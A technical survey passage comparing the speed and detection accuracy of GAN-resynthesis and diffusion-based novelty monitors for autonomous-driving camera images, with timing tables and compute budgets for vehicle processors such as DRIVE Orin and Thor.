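Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, chained three networks together:

1. A segmentation network, either PSPNet or Bayesian SegNet, gives every pixel a class label.
2. A GAN generator called pix2pixHD, trained on Cityscapes street images of 1024 × 512 pixels, paints a plausible scene from the label map.
3. A discrepancy network receives the camera frame, the painted image and the labels, and gives each pixel a novelty score.

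The discrepancy network uses VGG16, an older image classifier, to extract features from both images at several scales. It correlates the two sets of features, and a decoder turns the result into a map of scores.

The discrepancy network can be trained without unfamiliar objects. Lis and colleagues took correct label maps and gave some objects the wrong class. If a car is relabelled as a person, the generator produces a person where the photograph shows a car, and the discrepancy network learns to mark that area.

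The method misses an unfamiliar object when the GAN generates something similar from the object's label. In one example, the segmentation network labelled animals as people, and the discrepancy network did not flag the difference between the animals and the generated people. Lis and colleagues point out that the vehicle would still detect that something was there. The monitor also raised false alarms for familiar things that looked unusual, such as an odd fence or a dark sky.

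The 2019 paper gives no execution time. Its AUROC on Lost and Found was 0.82 for whole images and 0.93 for the road alone.

### SynBoost and its light version

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) introduces SynBoost to address a weakness of resynthesis alone. A segmentation network may label a dog as a patchwork of "person", "vegetation" and "terrain". The generator cannot produce a sensible image from these labels, which makes the comparison harder. But the patchwork is also a sign that the labels are uncertain, so SynBoost adds measures of uncertainty to the comparison.

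One measure is the entropy of the class probabilities. Another is

$$D = 1 - p_1 + p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the highest and second-highest class probabilities for a pixel. If they are 0.50 and 0.45, $D$ is 0.95. If they are 0.990 and 0.005, it is only 0.015. A third map, the perceptual difference, compares VGG features of the camera frame and the painted image. The comparison network uses all three maps as inputs, and the program then averages them into the final score.

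These additions greatly improved detection and added little processing time. On validation images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a corrected subset of Lost and Found, a version without them had an average precision (AP) of 15%. Training on real objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes raised AP to 39% without adding any processing time on the road. Feeding in the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. Averaging the maps into the final score lowered AP slightly, to 55%, but cut the false-positive rate at 95% detection from 66% to 40%.

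The large networks take up most of the execution time. Di Biase and colleagues timed each stage on a GTX 1080 Ti, a desktop card. For the light version, they replaced the segmentation network with ICNet and the generator with SPADE, both much faster.

| Stage | Image size | SynBoost | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 2048 × 1024 | 1,256 ms | 47 ms |
| Generator | 1024 × 512 | 192 ms | 62 ms |
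| Perceptual difference | 512 × 256 | 13 ms | 13 ms |
| Comparison network | 512 × 256 | 53 ms | 53 ms |
| Total | | 1,514 ms | 175 ms |
| Frames per second | | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| Total in frame periods of 33.3 ms | | 45 | 5.3 |

The light version is almost nine times faster, but 90% of the time saved comes from using ICNet as the segmentation network. The time for the other stages only halved, from 258 ms to 128 ms. In a vehicle, the segmentation network may also be the perception network, and ICNet is clearly worse at segmentation.

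The next table gives detection results on the validation images. The Static set contains Cityscapes images with objects pasted in. "Plain resynthesis" is Di Biase and colleagues' own version of the 2019 method, which uses the same segmentation network and generator as the full SynBoost.

| Measure | SynBoost | Light version | Plain resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, Lost & Found | 55.1% | 36.0% | 5.7% |
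| False-positive rate at 95% detection, Lost & Found | 39.6% | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| AP, Static | 61.5% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection, Static | 25.6% | 36.1% | 62.7% |
| Segmentation quality (mIoU), Cityscapes | 83.5% | 70.6% | 83.5% |

The light version of SynBoost lost about a third of its AP on Lost & Found and almost half on Static. It's unclear which replacement caused the drop, because Di Biase and colleagues changed both networks at once. The light version still had a much higher AP than plain resynthesis with the better networks, so SynBoost's uncertainty maps and training data seem to matter more than the quality of the resynthesised image.

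The light version of Di Biase and colleagues' method ran at 5.7 frames per second on a desktop card, and at the 95% setting it flagged nearly half of all ordinary pixels in the Lost & Found images. They conclude that the method's success with lighter networks makes it ready for autonomous machines, which is too optimistic for a road vehicle.

### Why the stages run in sequence

The generator cannot start until the label map exists, and the comparison cannot finish until the painted image exists. The response time is therefore at least

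$$R = C_{\text{seg}} + C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{cmp}}$$

where the three terms are the execution times of segmentation, painting and comparison. Extra processors do not remove any of these terms. A separate VAE monitor, by contrast, needs only the camera frame, so on a spare processor it can run at the same time as the perception network.

If a vehicle had four graphics cards like the GTX 1080 Ti and ran one stage of the light version on each, the chain could deliver up to 16 results per second instead of 5.7, because the slowest stage takes 62 ms. Each result would still arrive 175 ms after its frame, and a car at 100 km/h travels 4.9 m in that time. With the full version, the car would travel 42 m before the result arrived.

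The comparison network could extract features from the camera frame while the generator is still generating its image. This would probably save less than half of the comparison network's 53 ms, because it must still process the generated image in the same way afterwards.

*Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) criticises resynthesis for this serial processing and proposes a monitor, CosMe, that avoids it. CosMe trains a smaller network to imitate the segmentation network's features on familiar images. Both networks read the camera frame directly, so they can run in parallel, and a large disagreement between them indicates novelty. On the hidden Lost & Found test images, CosMe had an AP of 42.0% and a false-positive rate of 13.3%, compared with 43.2% and 15.8% for SynBoost.

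The paper doesn't report how long CosMe takes. On a single busy GPU its advantage would shrink, because the second network adds work and would compete with the first for the same cores.

### Timings on other graphics cards

Three later comparisons include times for GAN resynthesis, all on desktop or workstation graphics cards. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the public benchmark on which JSR-Net later did badly, timed the 2019 method and SynBoost on a Quadro P6000. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) and *DenseHybrid* (2022) give times on an RTX 3090 for images of about two megapixels.

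*Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents SynthCP, a resynthesis monitor designed to find both unfamiliar objects and ordinary segmentation errors. The RTX 3090 comparisons also cover SynthCP. All times in the table include segmentation.

| Method | Card | Time per frame | Frames per second | Frame periods of 33.3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis (Lis and colleagues) | Quadro P6000 | 1,430 ms | 0.70 | 43 |
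| SynBoost | Quadro P6000 | 2,090 ms | 0.48 | 63 |
| Maximised entropy (no generator) | Quadro P6000 | 1,070 ms | 0.93 | 32 |
| SynBoost | RTX 3090 | 1,056 ms | 0.95 | 32 |
| SynthCP | RTX 3090 | 147 ms | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Standardized Max Logits (no generator) | RTX 3090 | 75 ms | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| DenseHybrid (no generator) | RTX 3090 | 64 ms | 15.7 | 1.9 |

None of these methods can keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, even when nothing else is running on the card. The total times are a poor measure of how long the monitor itself takes, because they include segmentation networks that differ so much. Chan and colleagues measured 1,170 ms for SynBoost's type of segmentation network with only a simple confidence score added. Subtracting that from SynBoost's total leaves about 920 ms for the rest of the method, far more than the 258 ms that Di Biase and colleagues measured on a different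 card. The published figures don't show why the two differ so much.

*Standardized Max Logits* provides the fairest comparison because it ran SynthCP with its own segmentation network. The network alone took 60.5 ms and SynthCP took 146.9 ms in total, so resynthesising the scene and comparing it with the original added about 86 ms, or 2.6 frame periods. These steps also increased the arithmetic from 2,140 to 4,551 billion operations per frame. *DenseHybrid* repeats the 146.9 ms figure but mistakenly lists it as less than one frame per second.

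### Which shortcuts help

The most obvious way to save computation is to reuse the vehicle's own segmentation. If the vehicle already labels every frame, the light version of SynBoost adds only 128 ms of work per frame, which alone would allow 7.8 frames per second. The response time does not change, because the monitor still has to wait for the labels. Engineers would also have to retrain the comparison network for the vehicle's segmentation network, as Di Biase and colleagues did for ICNet.

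A smaller generator is another option. *GAN Compression* (2020) reports 9 to 29 times fewer multiply-adds, without visible loss of quality, for several image generators, including the SPADE-based GauGAN. If SPADE's 62 ms fell by a factor of nine, the light version would take 120 ms instead of 175 ms. This is a best case, since Yuhas and colleagues found that cutting a network's arithmetic shortens its execution time by much less on the Jetson Nano. The compression results also measure image quality, and a monitor's detection could get worse even if the images look the same.

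With reused labels and the smaller generator, the monitor would still add about 73 ms per frame on the GTX 1080 Ti. The comparison network alone takes 53 ms, or 1.6 frame periods, so a faster generator can't make the monitor run in real time on that card unless the comparison network shrinks too.

Lowering the resolution would speed up both networks, but SynBoost's comparison network already works at a quarter of the camera image's width and height. An obstacle 20 pixels wide in the original is only five pixels wide there. Di Biase and colleagues list objects that cover only a few pixels among the method's failures.

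*DenseHybrid* reports that SynBoost's AP on Lost and Found fell from 93.7% for obstacles 5 to 10 m away to 53.3% at 45 to 50 m, while its false-positive rate at 95% detection rose from 0.2% to 29.9%. The low resolution probably contributes to this decline with distance. A slower monitor must detect obstacles from farther away. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 m during the full version's 1,514 ms delay and needs another 24 m to brake at 4 m/s², so it must detect the obstacle from about 45 m away. With the light version's delay, about 27 m would be enough, but the distance results do not cover that version.

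The most radical shortcut is to remove the generator. In 2019, Lis and colleagues tested a discrepancy network that received only the camera frame and the labels. It was less accurate than the full method but still competitive. In the light version of SynBoost, omitting the resynthesis and the perceptual difference would save 75 ms, leaving a total of about 100 ms. The SynBoost paper does not report testing this.

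Checking only some frames also reduces the load but lengthens the detection delay. If nothing else used the GPU, the light version could process every sixth frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, with a longest delay of 375 ms.

### Repainting only the road

The published method for repainting only the road probably takes more computation than repainting the whole scene. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) takes the road and pavement area from the vehicle's segmentation and erases it piece by piece. A GAN trained to fill gaps in photographs repaints each piece from its surroundings. Any obstacle inside the piece disappears, and a discrepancy network marks where it was.

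Each piece is 200 × 200 pixels, and the GAN also reads a surrounding area of 400 × 400 pixels. Neighbouring pieces overlap by 70%, because the GAN tends to paint an obstacle back in if part of it is still visible. If the overlap applies in both directions, the pieces are 60 pixels apart, and the GAN repaints each road pixel about 11 times.

For a 2048 × 1024 image in which the road fills a third of the frame, this takes roughly 190 pieces. The GAN then processes about 31 million pixels, 15 times as many as the image contains. A graphics processor can handle many pieces in parallel, but the total amount of computation stays the same. Larger steps between pieces would reduce it, but might leave obstacles partly visible.

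The method finds more obstacles. Chan and colleagues compared it with other methods on 327 road images containing 388 obstacles. In the table, an obstacle counts as found if the overlap score for its marked area exceeds 25%.

| Method | AP | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Obstacles found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis (2019) | 37.2% | 4.7% | 102 | 743 |
| Road repainting (2020) | 52.6% | 47.1% | 309 | 580 |
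| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 255 | 352 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 252 | 151 |

Road repainting found three times as many obstacles as the 2019 method, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was ten times as high. It apparently scores a small share of obstacle pixels so low that any threshold that includes them also flags nearly half of the road. Even SynBoost produced about one false detection per image, which is too many for a vehicle to brake for each one.

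### What replaced GAN resynthesis

By 2021, methods that take the score directly from the segmentation network had overtaken resynthesis. The maximised-entropy method retrains that network on pictures of unrelated objects so that it assigns them similar probabilities across all classes. While driving, the program only has to compute the entropy of those probabilities. *Standardized Max Logits* needs no retraining. It takes each pixel's highest raw class score and adjusts it for the typical range of that class, which adds less than 1 ms. Most of its remaining 14 ms is spent replacing unreliable scores along object borders with scores from neighbouring pixels.

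DenseHybrid adds a small output branch to the segmentation network and combines its output with a likelihood computed from the existing class scores. This takes 2.8 ms on the RTX 3090, about a thirtieth of the time SynthCP takes to resynthesise the scene and compare it with the original. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, DenseHybrid reached an AP of 87.1%. On Lost and Found, SynBoost had a slightly higher AP than DenseHybrid, 81.7% against 78.7%, but about twice the false-positive rate.

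Researchers continued to use generative models. The 2022 survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* names NFlowJS as the best camera-based detector at the time. NFlowJS uses a generative model to create artificial anomalies for training, so the vehicle never has to run the generator.

More recent methods rely on large networks pretrained on huge image collections. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) adapts SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and uses successive frames together because an obstacle seen in one frame usually appears in the next. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses CLIP.

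Accuracy was probably the main reason for the change. The benchmarks rank methods by detection performance, and Chan and colleagues put their timings in an appendix. In their tests, the maximised-entropy method was only 25% faster than the 2019 resynthesis method, but its AP on obstacles was more than twice as high. Part of that lead comes from training on pictures of unrelated objects, which the 2019 method did not use. But *Standardized Max Logits* used no such pictures and still reached 36.6% AP on the Lost & Found validation images, compared with 6.5% for SynthCP. Using the highest class probability alone gave 6.0%, so SynthCP's extra 86 ms raised AP by only 0.5 percentage points.

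Speed did influence some designers. *Standardized Max Logits* marks which methods need an extra network, because of the time these methods take, and *DenseHybrid* concludes that resynthesis is unsuitable for real-time use. But methods without a generator are not always fast. The RbA baseline, for example, took longer per image on an A100 than SynthCP did on an RTX 3090.

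## Scoring frames with a diffusion model

GAN resynthesis runs its generator once per frame, but a diffusion model that rebuilds an image runs its network once for every denoising step. The slowest diffusion monitor in a 2026 comparison took more than three minutes per image on a data-centre card. Newer methods run the network between one and about 200 times, and in some tests they detect novelty better than a full reconstruction does. Most of these tests use small photographs, but one method, which denoises a segmentation network's features, has results on road scenes.

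### What each denoising step costs

Because the best amount of noise depends on the novelty, many diffusion monitors noise and denoise the frame from several starting levels and combine the results. With $S$ starting points, $K$ denoising steps from each and a time $c$ per network evaluation, the execution time is

$$C = S \times K \times c$$

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) timed DDPM-OOD, which compares reconstructions from several noise levels, on an A100 data-centre card. It took 3.62 s for 350 evaluations, so $c$ was 10.3 ms. At that speed, a monitor with five starting points and ten steps from each would need 50 evaluations, or 517 ms. This is 15.5 frame periods of 33.3 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m.

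The five starting points don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor with enough idle capacity could process them in parallel. But the steps from each starting point have to run in sequence, because each step takes the previous step's output as input. The response time would still be at least 103 ms, or about three frame periods.

The table shows the other methods that Javid and colleagues timed on one image at a time. The AUROC is the average over 12 pairings of four image collections, with one collection serving as familiar and another as novel in each pairing.

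| Method | What it measures | Network evaluations | Time per image | Frame periods of 33.3 ms | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | error after repainting hidden parts of the image | 10,000 | 190.85 s | 5,726 | 0.771 |
| EigenScore | uncertainty about the denoised image | 7,000 | 9.48 s | 284 | 0.838 |
| DDPM-OOD | reconstruction error from several noise levels | 350 | 3.62 s | 109 | 0.817 |
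| DiffPath | shape of the path from image to noise | 10 | 0.29 s | 8.7 | 0.784 |
| DUO | reconstruction error and sensitivity of features | 197 | 0.28 s | 8.4 | 0.897 |
| GEPC | consistency across transformed copies of the image | 16 | 0.15 s | 4.5 | 0.784 |

None of these methods can keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, even on an A100. The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to how long a method takes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, which is designed to use one diffusion model for many kinds of familiar data. DUO needs 20 times as many evaluations as DiffPath but takes about as long, because most of its evaluations can run in parallel, while DiffPath has to follow its path step by step.

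All of these methods would be slower on camera images. CIFAR10, one of the four collections, contains images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a 1280 × 720 frame has 900 times as many pixels.

### Denoising features instead of pixels

*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) presents DOoD, a monitor that saves computation by denoising the features of a segmentation network instead of large images. The segmentation network's encoder divides the image into square patches and produces a list of numbers, or feature vector, for each. A second network learns to remove noise from the feature vectors of Cityscapes street images. If the vehicle already runs the segmentation network, DOoD can share its encoder.

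The denoising network processes each patch separately. A U-Net, the usual network for image diffusion, also uses the neighbouring patches, which can help it denoise an unfamiliar object well and so hide the novelty. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road photographs with unusual objects, replacing the U-Net with the patch-by-patch network raised AP from 67.3% to 84.7%.

DOoD doesn't rebuild the features. It adds known noise $\varepsilon$ to a feature vector, asks the network for its estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of that noise, and compares the directions of the two:

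$$e_t = -\frac{\hat{\varepsilon} \cdot \varepsilon}{\|\hat{\varepsilon}\| \, \|\varepsilon\|}$$

Suppose the added noise is (3, 4). An estimate of (6, 8) is twice as long but points in the same direction, so $e_t$ is −1, the lowest possible novelty score. An estimate of (4, −3) is at a right angle to the true noise, so $e_t$ is 0. The monitor computes $e_t$ for the 25 lowest noise levels, adds the results, giving noisier levels more weight, and averages the sum with a measure of the segmentation network's uncertainty.

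Each noise level takes one evaluation, whereas reconstructing the features from level $t$ takes $t$ evaluations in sequence. Galesso and colleagues compared three scores on the same diffusion model, using one noise level at a time:

| Score | Evaluations for level $t$ | AP at the lowest level | AP at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | $t$, in sequence | 52.5% | 84.6% |
| Squared error of the estimated noise | 1 | 78.9% | 86.7% |
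| Direction of the estimated noise | 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

On RoadAnomaly, the slowest score was also the least accurate. The direction score has another practical advantage because it worked best at the lowest noise level, whereas finding the best level for the reconstruction error would require examples of novelty.

The next table compares the complete DOoD monitor with RbA, which takes its score directly from a segmentation network. Neither trains on examples of unfamiliar objects. DOoD uses a segmentation network called Segmenter in the first two rows and a larger one called SETR in the others.

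| Test set | DOoD, AP | DOoD, false-positive rate at 95% detection | RbA, AP | RbA, false-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 89.1% | 8.8% | 78.5% | 11.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 90.8% | 8.4% | 86.1% | 15.9% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 79.3% | 6.5% | 59.1% | 17.7% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 64.4% | 27.7% | 61.0% | 10.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 64.3% | 2.6% | 87.9% | 3.3% |

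DOoD was better on the first three sets but had trouble with the small obstacles in the last two. On the final set, even SynBoost had a higher AP (70.3%). Galesso and colleagues blame the low resolution of the feature maps. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, an obstacle 20 pixels wide covers little more than one patch, and most of the patches it touches also contain road.

DOoD also did well on WD-Pascal, a set of road scenes in adverse weather and light. Its AP was 81.6%, compared with 73.0% for RbA.

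### How fast the feature monitor runs

Engineers can make DOoD faster by using fewer noise levels. On RoadAnomaly, reducing the number of levels from 25 to ten lowered AP from 89.1% to 87.9%. Using five levels removed 80% of the denoising work and lowered AP to 86.1%.

Galesso and colleagues report that DOoD with five levels takes about as long as earlier methods on an RTX 3090 desktop card. RbA, the fastest of the three methods they compared, took 183 ms per image on an A100 in a later test, so DOoD probably takes several frame periods on the RTX 3090. This is a rough inference, since the image sizes and networks may differ between the tests.

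Much of that time belongs to the segmentation network, which a vehicle may need anyway. But the denoising network is not cheap either. It has 12 blocks with two fully connected layers each, and the width of these layers equals the length $d$ of the feature vector. For $P$ patches and $L$ noise levels, it needs at least

$$24 \times d^2 \times P \times L$$

multiply-adds. With 768 numbers per vector and patches of 16 × 16 pixels, common values for this type of encoder, a 1280 × 720 image has 3,600 patches. One noise level then takes about 51 billion multiply-adds, five take 255 billion and 25 take 1.3 trillion. By the same kind of rough count, JSR-Net's reconstruction decoder needs 21 billion.

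All noise levels can run as one batch, so 25 levels need not take 25 times as long as one on an otherwise idle GPU. They still require 25 times as much computation, which delays the perception network when the GPU is busy. Memory is less of a concern, because DOoD used 1.87 GB at each of the three settings, while a monitor that compares features with stored examples used 4.58 GB.

### SCOPED and the cost of measuring curvature

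Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, apply the idea of scoring without reconstruction to whole images. A diffusion network's noise estimate also reveals the gradient $s(x)$ of the log-probability, which shows how steeply the probability changes around an image $x$. SCOPED compares the gradient's squared length with the curvature $\kappa(x)$, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes:

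$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}$$

For familiar data, the numerator and denominator are equal on average, so $T$ should be close to 1. In an idealised collection of 32 × 32 colour images whose 3,072 values vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, $T$ is the squared length of the image divided by 3,072, and it nearly always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An image with every value at 0 has $T = 0$ and would count as novel, but a monitor that used only the probability would accept it because it is the single most probable image.

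On real images, the usual value of $T$ depends on the data and the noise level. The program therefore records $T$ for many familiar images and treats a new image as novel if its $T$ was rare among them. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the higher novelty score.

Computing the exact curvature would require a separate calculation for each of the 3,072 values. SCOPED instead estimates it by calculating how the network's output changes when the input moves in a random direction. This calculation, a Jacobian–vector product, takes about as much computation as one network evaluation. Scoring at two noise levels takes the equivalent of four evaluations, and a simpler version with one level takes two.

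Barkley and colleagues claim an order of magnitude fewer evaluations than earlier diffusion methods. The saving is even larger than that compared with DDPM-OOD's 350, but DiffPath and another method in their table, MSMA, need only ten. Against these, the standard version of SCOPED saves a factor of 2.5, and it was less accurate:

| Method | Equivalent evaluations | Mean AUROC over nine pairings |
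|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.928 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED, two noise levels | 4 | 0.892 |
| SCOPED, one noise level | 2 | 0.884 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 0.742 |

The paper reports the number of evaluations but not execution times. SCOPED's evaluations can run in parallel, so it could respond more than 2.5 times as fast as DiffPath.

The choice of noise levels also matters more than is apparent from the averages. With CIFAR10 images as familiar and CelebA faces as novel, levels 1 and 300 gave an AUROC of 0.940, while levels 1 and 200 gave 0.285, far worse than chance. Barkley and colleagues chose level 300 using only familiar images, because most of the picture remains at that level, but level 200 would also have looked acceptable by that reasoning.

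### One pass and a few internal values

The rankings of these methods change from paper to paper. On the same nine pairings, SCOPED's AUROC averaged 0.892 in its own paper but 0.803 in the results of Javid and colleagues. DDPM-OOD averaged 0.742 in the first paper and 0.886 in the second, where it ranked above SCOPED. Different diffusion models may explain part of this. Barkley and colleagues used a model trained on faces for every pairing, even when the familiar images were house numbers.

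*Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this problem by testing every detector with the same diffusion models, matched noise levels and a common count of evaluations. It also proposes a detector that needs one evaluation per image and no Jacobian–vector products.

Their program adds a little noise to the image, runs the diffusion network once and records the outputs of one or two internal layers. For each channel of a layer, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the image. It then compares each of these values $z_j$ with the mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$ of the same value in familiar images:

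$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{v_j}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values. If one value has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 in familiar images and equals 3 in the new one, it contributes 4 to the sum, compared with an average of 1 for a familiar image. The strongest single-evaluation version uses two layers, one deep in the encoder and one late in the decoder. A version with only the decoder layer performed almost as well, which suggests that a detector can get much of the useful information without completing denoising.

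A single pass through DDPM-OOD's model took 10.3 ms on an A100, which is 31% of a frame period. But the main tests used small images such as CIFAR10's, so a pass over a camera image could take much longer.

This detector no longer needs to generate anything. It resembles the monitors that compute statistics of a perception network's features, but it needs a second large network to produce its features. On a vehicle, the extra network is worthwhile only if its features reveal novelty much better than the perception network's features, which are already in memory. A fair test would apply the same formula to both networks' features on driving images.

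### When novel images are easier to rebuild

DUO uses a second measurement alongside the reconstruction error because a diffusion model can reconstruct novel images as well as or better than familiar ones. Javid and colleagues explain this with an example in which familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and novel data lie halfway between them.

The same effect appears in an example with single numbers. Suppose the familiar values are −1 and +1, each equally common, and a novel value is 0. Heavy noise hides which familiar value an input came from, so the denoiser's best estimate is close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for the familiar values and about 0 for the novel one, the reverse of what a monitor needs. After light noise, the denoiser moves the novel value to −1 or +1, so the novel value has the larger error, as it should.

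The denoiser's sensitivity to its input can still reveal the novelty. With noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal denoiser in this example is $\tanh(x)$. Its slope is 1 at the novel value and 0.42 at the familiar ones, so a small change in the input shifts the output more when the input lies between the two groups.

DUO measures this sensitivity in an intermediate layer, since later layers may weaken it. It pushes the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions at three noise levels, which takes 32 × 2 × 3 = 192 evaluations. The other five of the 197 evaluations are for the reconstruction error. The program uses familiar images to put both measurements on a common scale, then takes their weighted average as the final score.

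The designers chose the layer using rotated and flipped copies of familiar images as stand-ins for novel ones. They could therefore tune the detector without the novel test images, unlike the designers of the two compressed VAE monitors on the Jetson Nano.

DUO had the highest average AUROC in its comparison, but it did not work on every pairing. When CelebA was the familiar collection, DUO separated the other three from it almost perfectly. Its AUROC was only 0.544, compared with 0.887 for DiffPath, when CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects, was familiar and CelebA was novel.

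Reducing the number of directions is the obvious way to make DUO faster. When Javid and colleagues varied this number and three other settings, the average AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.901. But DUO would have to run more than eight times faster on the A100 to finish within one frame period.

The main image tests of SCOPED, DUO and the single-pass detector contain no driving scenes, and the measured times come from a data-centre card. The tests are also easier in one respect than a vehicle's task, because the whole picture changes between familiar and unfamiliar images, for example from a face to a house number. An unfamiliar object on the road may fill only a small part of an otherwise ordinary frame, and a single score for the whole image could miss it.

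### Steps and samples in a driving planner

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes EnDfuser, a diffusion planner built for the CARLA simulator. EnDfuser provides measured times per step for a complete driving system, though it is not a novelty monitor. It uses features from cameras and lidar to denoise random trajectories into possible paths for the next two seconds. The times in the table include the perception network and are calculated from the frame rates on an RTX 4090, a desktop card.

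| Denoising steps | Trajectories | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 29.8 | 33.6 ms |
| 2 | 128 | 29.0 | 34.4 ms |
| 2 | 256 | 26.7 | 37.4 ms |
| 4 | 128 | 25.9 | 38.6 ms |
| 8 | 128 | 20.9 | 47.8 ms |
| 16 | 128 | 15.1 | 66.2 ms |

With 128 trajectories, each additional step takes about 2.3 ms. Extrapolating to zero steps suggests that everything else takes about 30 ms. At 30 frames per second, each frame has a budget of about 33 ms, so there is time for only one step.

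The number of trajectories affects response time much less than the number of steps. Going from one trajectory to 128 added 0.9 ms, because the card processed them in parallel, and another 128 added 3.0 ms. A diffusion monitor's separate starting points play the same role as these trajectories, so adding starting points may lengthen the response time less than adding steps. But each trajectory is only 16 numbers, and full camera images would use up the card's idle capacity much sooner.

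How the network was trained also affects how many steps it needs. A version that predicts the clean trajectory directly could drive after two steps, while one that predicts the noise needed at least ten to drive equally well. At 2.3 ms per step, the difference is about 18 ms per frame.

Distillation could similarly reduce the number of steps in a reconstruction monitor by training a student network to do in one step what the original does in many. Engineers would have to test separately how well the student detects novel frames. The DOoD results suggest that a monitor may not need the finished reconstruction, in which case a single-evaluation score would be simpler than distillation.

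EnDfuser's trajectories can also serve as a warning signal. Wintel and colleagues added a rule that brakes when the planned speeds differ too much. On one set of routes, this reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and its overall driving score did not improve. On another set, the score rose by 1.7%. The rule takes almost no extra time because the planner has already produced the trajectories. However, it detects disagreement among plans rather than unfamiliar images, so it would not trigger if an unfamiliar object led all 128 trajectories to the same wrong speed.

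## Fitting a monitor onto a current vehicle processor

Checking eight cameras with the β-VAE encoder, a small novelty monitor, would take an estimated 8% to 64% of GPU time on NVIDIA's DRIVE Orin, a current vehicle processor. This estimate is based on measurements and excludes image resizing and the wait for the perception network. In theory, the encoder would need only about 0.2% of the chip's official peak computing power.

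### Orin and Thor on paper

DRIVE Orin and its successor, DRIVE Thor, each combine CPU cores, a GPU and several specialised accelerators on one chip with shared memory. Makers rate such chips in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and count a multiply-add as two operations. The figures for Thor come from NVIDIA (2025), and those for Orin come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, except the power figure, which comes from a conference presentation by Ditty (2022).

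| | DRIVE Orin | DRIVE Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Official 8-bit peak | 254 TOPS | 1,000 TOPS |
| Official 4-bit peak | none given | 2,000 TOPS |
| Number formats | 8-bit integer, 16- and 32-bit floating point | the same, plus 8- and 4-bit floating point |
| Memory bandwidth | about 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power | 50–60 W air-cooled, 100 W liquid-cooled | 350 W for the whole development kit |
| Other accelerators | deep-learning accelerator (DLA), vision accelerators | vision accelerator, optical-flow accelerator |

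The official peak ratings are higher than a monitor is likely to reach. The DLA provides 87 of Orin's 254 TOPS, which leaves 167 for the GPU. The ratings also appear to assume sparse networks, in which half of the weights are zero in a pattern that lets the hardware skip them, but an ordinary VAE encoder is dense. For Jetson Thor, a robotics version of the chip, NVIDIA gives a peak of 1,035 trillion 8-bit operations per second for sparse networks and 517 trillion for dense ones.

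Each of the two chips in Tesla's 2019 driving computer is rated at about 74 TOPS for 8-bit integers but has a main-memory bandwidth of only 68 GB/s. The whole computer uses about 72 W. Each chip has two neural-network accelerators with 32 MB of fast memory apiece. In 8 bits, the β-VAE encoder's weights take up about 9 MB and its largest layer output 6.4 MB, so both could stay in one accelerator's fast memory. The slow main memory would then limit a small monitor much less.

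### A budget for eight cameras

Eight cameras at 30 frames per second produce 240 images per second. The encoder needs 1.17 billion multiply-adds per image, so the total is

$$240 \times 2 \times 1.17 \times 10^9 \approx 0.56 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second. That is 0.22% of Orin's official peak and 0.06% of Thor's.

Going by its layer sizes, the encoder moves about 18 million intermediate values to and from memory for each image and reads about 9 million weights. In 16-bit arithmetic this comes to 55 MB per image, or 13 GB/s for eight cameras. The encoder therefore uses 6.6% of Orin's memory bandwidth, thirty times its share of peak arithmetic throughput. Software that merges each convolution with the pooling step after it would avoid much of this traffic.

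A processor can reach its peak arithmetic rate only if a network performs enough operations on each byte fetched from memory. *GTR* (2026), which presents networks for object detection and similar tasks, puts this threshold at 1,032 operations per byte for 16-bit arithmetic on DRIVE Thor. The β-VAE encoder performs about 42, too few to reach the peak. GTR's smallest object detector, optimised for Thor, processes up to 571 images per second, which takes about 19 trillion operations per second. This is 7% of the peak rate calculated from the threshold and Thor's memory bandwidth.

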